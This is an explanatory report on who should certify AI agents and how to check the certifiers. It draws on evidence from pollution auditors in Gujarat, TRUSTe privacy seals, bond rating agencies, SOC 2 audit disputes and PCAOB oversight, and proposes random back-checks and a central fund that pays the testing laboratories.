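The evidence on the drawbacks of requiring a new assessment or permission for changes comes mostly from how companies have reacted to older rules. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead European device makers to sell AI that no longer changes. In the United States, cloud companies had to ask permission for significant changes to services that government customers used. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) calls this one of the largest historical incentives for building separate government versions, and FedRAMP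 now lets companies choose to give notice instead. Stopping updates would be worse for an agent than for a medical scanner in one respect, because attackers would have more time to learn the agent's weaknesses.

Automated tests weaken the objection for ordinary errors. If it costs 50 cents to run the claims agent on one past claim, a partial retest with 1,600 claims costs $800. In the original trial, adjusters graded 5,000 new decisions, which would cost $100,000 at $20 each. These prices are assumptions, but the retest would still be far cheaper if they were wrong by a factor of ten. Checking whether the tools have changed costs almost nothing, so the insurer would pay for a retest only after a change.

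Cheap tests are also easy to repeat until one goes well. The laboratory should therefore count every attempt and replace the past claims regularly.

The insurer cannot tell from past claims how the agent would respond to a new kind of attack, and specialists who can find one will remain expensive, so it has good reason to leave out the email tool unless the agent needs it.

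## Who should certify agents, and who checks the certifiers?

An independent laboratory is the best body to certify how an AI agent behaves, as long as the developer does not choose the laboratory or pay it directly, and someone else rechecks a sample of its results. Few certification schemes meet both conditions. In an experiment with pollution auditors in India, a reform that included both cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

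### What each candidate can see and gain

Khan considers five possible issuers for the agent passport. Each one lacks a full view of the agent, stands to gain from a good result, or both.

| Issuer | What it can see | What it gains from a good result | What it could sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The model and its training | More sales of the model | The model's name and version |
| Platform | The agent's full configuration | More customers for the platform | The tools and settings |
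| Deployer | Its own instructions, and the agent's daily work | More customers for the agent | The limits and the person responsible |
| Independent auditor | Whatever the client lets it examine | Repeat business | The evaluation |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | No sale, but perhaps less political pressure | An approval, where the law requires one |

The platform sees the most, but it could lose customers by reporting problems with their agents. The auditor is the most independent of the four private candidates, though hiring one adds cost and delay. Khan suggests a modest role for the regulator. It could set the passport's format and punish companies for false entries, as happens with drug tracking in the United States, without examining every agent.

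Khan proposes that each party sign only the fields it knows. In the claims agent's passport, the model maker would sign for the model version, the platform for the tool list, the insurer for the $5,000 limit, and the laboratory for the 5.2% error rate. A buyer who found a false entry would know whom to hold responsible, and the insurer would not have to vouch for a model it cannot inspect.

However, an agent can be unsafe even if every signer is honest. The insurer's letter-reading agent became unsafe once it had an email tool. Someone therefore has to test the assembled agent and sign for the result. An outside laboratory is the best candidate, but it usually depends on the client for its next contract.

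### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hires and pays a private auditor, who measures its air and water pollution for the state regulator. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. Despite these rules, factories paid about $480 for an audit that would cost around $800 to do properly at a typical textile plant, which suggests that auditors were skipping some measurements.

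Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform at 473 factories over two years. They randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, whatever it reported.
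3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the factories under the old system, without warning those factories' auditors that this might happen.

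| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' soot and dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the colleges reported that 59% did. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the reform changed what auditors reported even within the same firm. So the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the new scheme.

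Factories under the new system also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories polluted less. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to fear from an accurate report.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as one package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The higher fee alone is unlikely to explain the result, because auditors could have earned even more by taking it and still inventing the readings. The reform did not end false reporting, as the 39% figure shows. The money came from funds raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test whether factories would accept a levy to pay for such a system.

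The factories were all in one state and most were textile plants, but an agent's certifier faces much the same temptation as the auditors did. Back-checks should be easier for agents in one respect, because a laboratory can often save an agent's settings and run the same version again, while a factory's pollution varies from day to day. But Gujarat had legal limits to judge readings against, and AIUC-1's text gives no pass marks.

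### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

A lenient certifier may attract the applicants who most need to look trustworthy. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked TRUSTe's members against data on about half a million popular sites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, whose software filled in each site's sign-up form with a new email address, counted the messages that followed, and installed any downloads on a test computer. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

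Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these measures, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In this sample, 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for each site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

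TRUSTe certified Maxmoolah.com, a site that offered "free" gifts and where registering brought 485 emails a week. Such a site has more to gain from a seal than a famous shop does, and TRUSTe made the seal easy to get by relying largely on applicants' own statements. TRUSTe also received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 without requiring any member to change its practices.

Edelman suggests that users can go on trusting a seal for years after it stops being reliable, because they judge it by the sites that had it earlier. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 turned out to be untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had only recent data on how the sites behaved, so these figures assume that their behaviour never changed. If the pattern is real, AIUC-1's well-known early customers are weak evidence about who will hold the certificate in 2030.

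TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. These figures show that TRUSTe did some screening, but not how members behaved afterwards. The seal's scope was a better defence, because TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or ban bundled advertising software. Edelman replies that users took the seal as a general sign of good practice.

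BBBOnLine, a rival seal, examined applicants more closely. Three of its 287 sites in the sample (1%) were untrustworthy, too few to show that closer checks worked. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate was slightly unfavorable to BBBOnLine. Its checks caused a backlog, and it later closed the privacy seal to new applicants. A strict certifier of agents could face the same problems if its competitors were quicker.

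### Ratings paid for by the companies rated

Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser calls this the closest precedent for AIUC's position as both certifier and insurer. Ratings of mortgage securities turned out to be badly inflated. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

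The fees were only part of the cause. The agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the fees mattered. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency and found that its internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, so at least some of its staff could see the problem.

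In 2008, New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for their work upfront, so that a disappointed client could not avoid the bill by going elsewhere. A testing laboratory could adopt the same rule at no cost. But the client could still choose a more lenient laboratory next time.

### The accusations about SOC 2 reports

The most serious recent accusations about security audits are unproven. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up that sells software for passing audits, of faking its customers' compliance. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleges that the company invented evidence and wrote conclusions that auditors approved without proper checks.

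The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) describes the writer as a former client and reports that Delve had been valued at $300 million. The founders deny the allegations, which they call a smear campaign based on invented claims and selected screenshots. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. The Tech's April article mentions no finding by a court or regulator. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that a class action followed, but it treats the accusations as established, so it is a poor guide to whether they have been proved.

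Part of the dispute concerns nearly identical reports. Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Templates could explain repeated wording, but they would be a much weaker explanation if auditors had recorded the same risks and sample sizes for companies with very different systems.

Accountants were worried about rushed SOC 2 work before the accusations appeared. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reports that some software vendors promised results in weeks or even hours and passed customers to networks of accounting firms they had built. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said any five reports from such a firm might be the same apart from the client's logo. Schellman competes for this work, but its claim is easy to check by comparing reports.

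The AICPA, whose rules govern SOC 2, has since told peer reviewers, who are accountants from other firms, to make that check. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, when a firm's timetable looks unrealistic, reviewers may compare about five of its reports, prepared under different partners, to look for identical tests and risk assessments. An enrolled firm needs a review once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out that a new firm can therefore sell reports for some time before anyone examines its work.

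IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on the certifications in question may be legally liable if those certifications are flawed.

### When the certifier also sells the insurance

AIUC combines more roles than any of the certifiers described so far. It writes the AIUC-1 standard, authorises the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. According to Zeltser, the critic Zack Korman argues that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. For example, AIUC could sell more insurance by making its tests easier.

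AIUC's founders say that lax certification would hurt AIUC itself, because it would have to cover losses on the agents it certified. Underwriters Laboratories is a good precedent, since its tests also served the insurers that paid for losses. TRUSTe and the credit rating agencies, by contrast, did not promise to pay the people who relied on them.

The strength of the reply depends on how much of the damage AIUC pays for. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careless company's agent will cause an average of $400,000 of damage a year, and that AIUC would earn $100,000 a year in fees and premiums by certifying and insuring the agent.

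| Who bears the damage | What AIUC pays | AIUC's yearly result |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC bears all of it | $400,000 | Loses $300,000 |
| A larger insurer bears 90% | $40,000 | Gains $60,000 |
| The policy excludes half, and a larger insurer bears half of the rest | $100,000 | Breaks even |
| 80% falls on people who never claim | $80,000 | Gains $20,000 |

The founders' reply is convincing only in the first row. The second row is a real possibility for any young insurer, since start-ups often sell policies on which a larger insurer pays most of the claims. Neither Zeltser nor Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, says how much of each loss AIUC bears.

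An insurer's incentive to prevent harm also depends on the policy's limits and exclusions. Neely says AIUC's business is based on the idea that a $20 coding agent can do $200 million of damage. If a policy covered only $10 million of that, the insurer would have no financial reason to prevent the other $190 million. It would also have little reason to test thoroughly for prompt injection if the policy excluded it.

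Harm to outsiders often produces no claim. A homeowner whom the claims agent wrongly refuses may never learn of the mistake. The valve buyer might notice a false delivery date, but would probably have to show that the supplier was legally at fault before the supplier's insurer paid.

Even an insurer that pays for all the damage can cover a dangerous agent if it charges more. If AIUC charged the careless company $500,000, it would still profit on average after paying for the $400,000 of damage. Insurance gives AIUC a good reason to measure the risk accurately, but the certificate shows a buyer only that the agent passed. Neely argues that "the premium becomes the audit". If so, the buyer should ask what the premium, the limit and the exclusions are.

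Insurance claims may also arrive too slowly to correct a lenient certifier. Suppose AIUC insures 50 agents, each with a 2% chance of a serious loss in any year, and weaker tests raise that chance to 4%. The average would rise from one serious loss a year to two, and AIUC could need about five years to distinguish the increase from bad luck. AIUC has raised $40 million, according to Neely, and its investors will probably judge its growth before then.

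### Accreditation and an overseer

An outside accreditation body could remove one of AIUC's conflicts of interest by taking over the approval of AIUC's auditors. It could also stop AIUC's staff from helping companies prepare for AIUC's tests, as the rules for ISO 42001 certifiers would.

Accreditation is unlikely to be enough, though. Gujarat's auditors were officially certified and risked losing their licences, but still misreported 29% of readings. An accreditation body that reads a laboratory's procedures and watches a few tests could miss the same problem, so someone also has to check the results.

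American financial auditing has a stronger model, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work, investigates failures and imposes fines. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit to oversee the auditors of companies that build the most capable AI. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, and that people wait before moving between jobs at AI companies and jobs in auditing. Two of the paper's authors work for AIUC, which such a body might supervise.

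The PCAOB also publishes its inspection findings. In its 2023 inspections, staff concluded that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits examined, although staff choose many audits because they look risky. The Journal of Accountancy reports that such failures became significantly less common between the 2024 and 2025 audits. Nobody publishes comparable figures for agent certificates, so a buyer cannot tell how careful a laboratory is.

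### Rechecking the results

Back-checks would be the most useful addition for agents, and they need no new law. Suppose a laboratory reports that an agent makes serious errors in 1% of claims. A second laboratory tests the same version on 200 new claims and raises an alarm if it finds six or more serious errors. If the reported rate is accurate, the chance of a false alarm is about 2%. If the true rate is 5%, the chance that the second laboratory raises the alarm is about 94%.

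With back-checks on a random fifth of certificates, a laboratory that reported 5% as 1% for ten agents would have about an 87% chance of setting off at least one alarm. An alarm should lead to an investigation rather than automatic punishment, because honest laboratories will sometimes set one off by chance.

The second laboratory needs its own test cases and must not know the first result. It also needs the exact version of the agent that was originally tested, so the operator would have to keep that version available. This may be impossible if the maker of the underlying model has retired it.

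### Who would pay?

A central fund could pay for both the tests and the rechecks. If 500 developers each paid $20,000, the fund would have $10 million. Rechecking 100 of their agents at $5,000 each would cost $500,000, or 5% of the total. The fund would choose each agent's laboratory at random from those with the right skills, and pay the same fee whether the agent passes or fails.

This would remove some useful competition, because developers could no longer reward a laboratory for finding more problems or working faster. A laboratory paid a flat fee is also tempted to do as little as possible. Duflo and colleagues addressed this temptation by paying for accuracy, and their non-experimental evidence suggests that it helped. An agent fund could also pay laboratories for accuracy, using the results of its back-checks.

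Getting developers to participate is a harder problem. The law required Gujarat's factories to submit an audit, but a developer that dislikes its assigned laboratory can leave a voluntary scheme for a more lenient one. A group of large buyers or a marketplace for agents could prevent this by accepting only certificates from the fund.

### Failure rates and liability

Certifiers should also publish how many agents fail, but that figure is easy to misread. TRUSTe had a 12% failure rate but still certified bad sites. A low rate at AIUC could mean the tests are easy, or that its staff had already helped applicants fix their agents. A buyer would learn more about the certifier from the share of its results that back-checks contradict. Edelman proposes publishing complaints about certified companies as well, as American regulators do for airlines.

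Liability would give a certifier a reason to care about harm even if it sells no insurance. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its seal, although sites displayed the seal so that users would. Edelman argues that a certifier that fails to take reasonable care should face lawsuits for its worst mistakes. Liability would matter even more under laws like the one proposed in California, which would give certified developers a defence in court, so an injured person might have only the certifier to sue.

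Edelman acknowledges that liability would raise certifiers' costs, and that similar lawsuits against rating agencies and auditors have had mixed results. A certifier that had to pay for every failure might refuse to test new kinds of agents. A narrower rule would make it liable for careless testing but not for every mistake the agent makes. Under that rule, the valve buyer could sue the laboratory for reporting 3,000 trials when it ran only 300. If the laboratory ran all 3,000 properly and the agent later invented a delivery date, the buyer's claim would be against the supplier.
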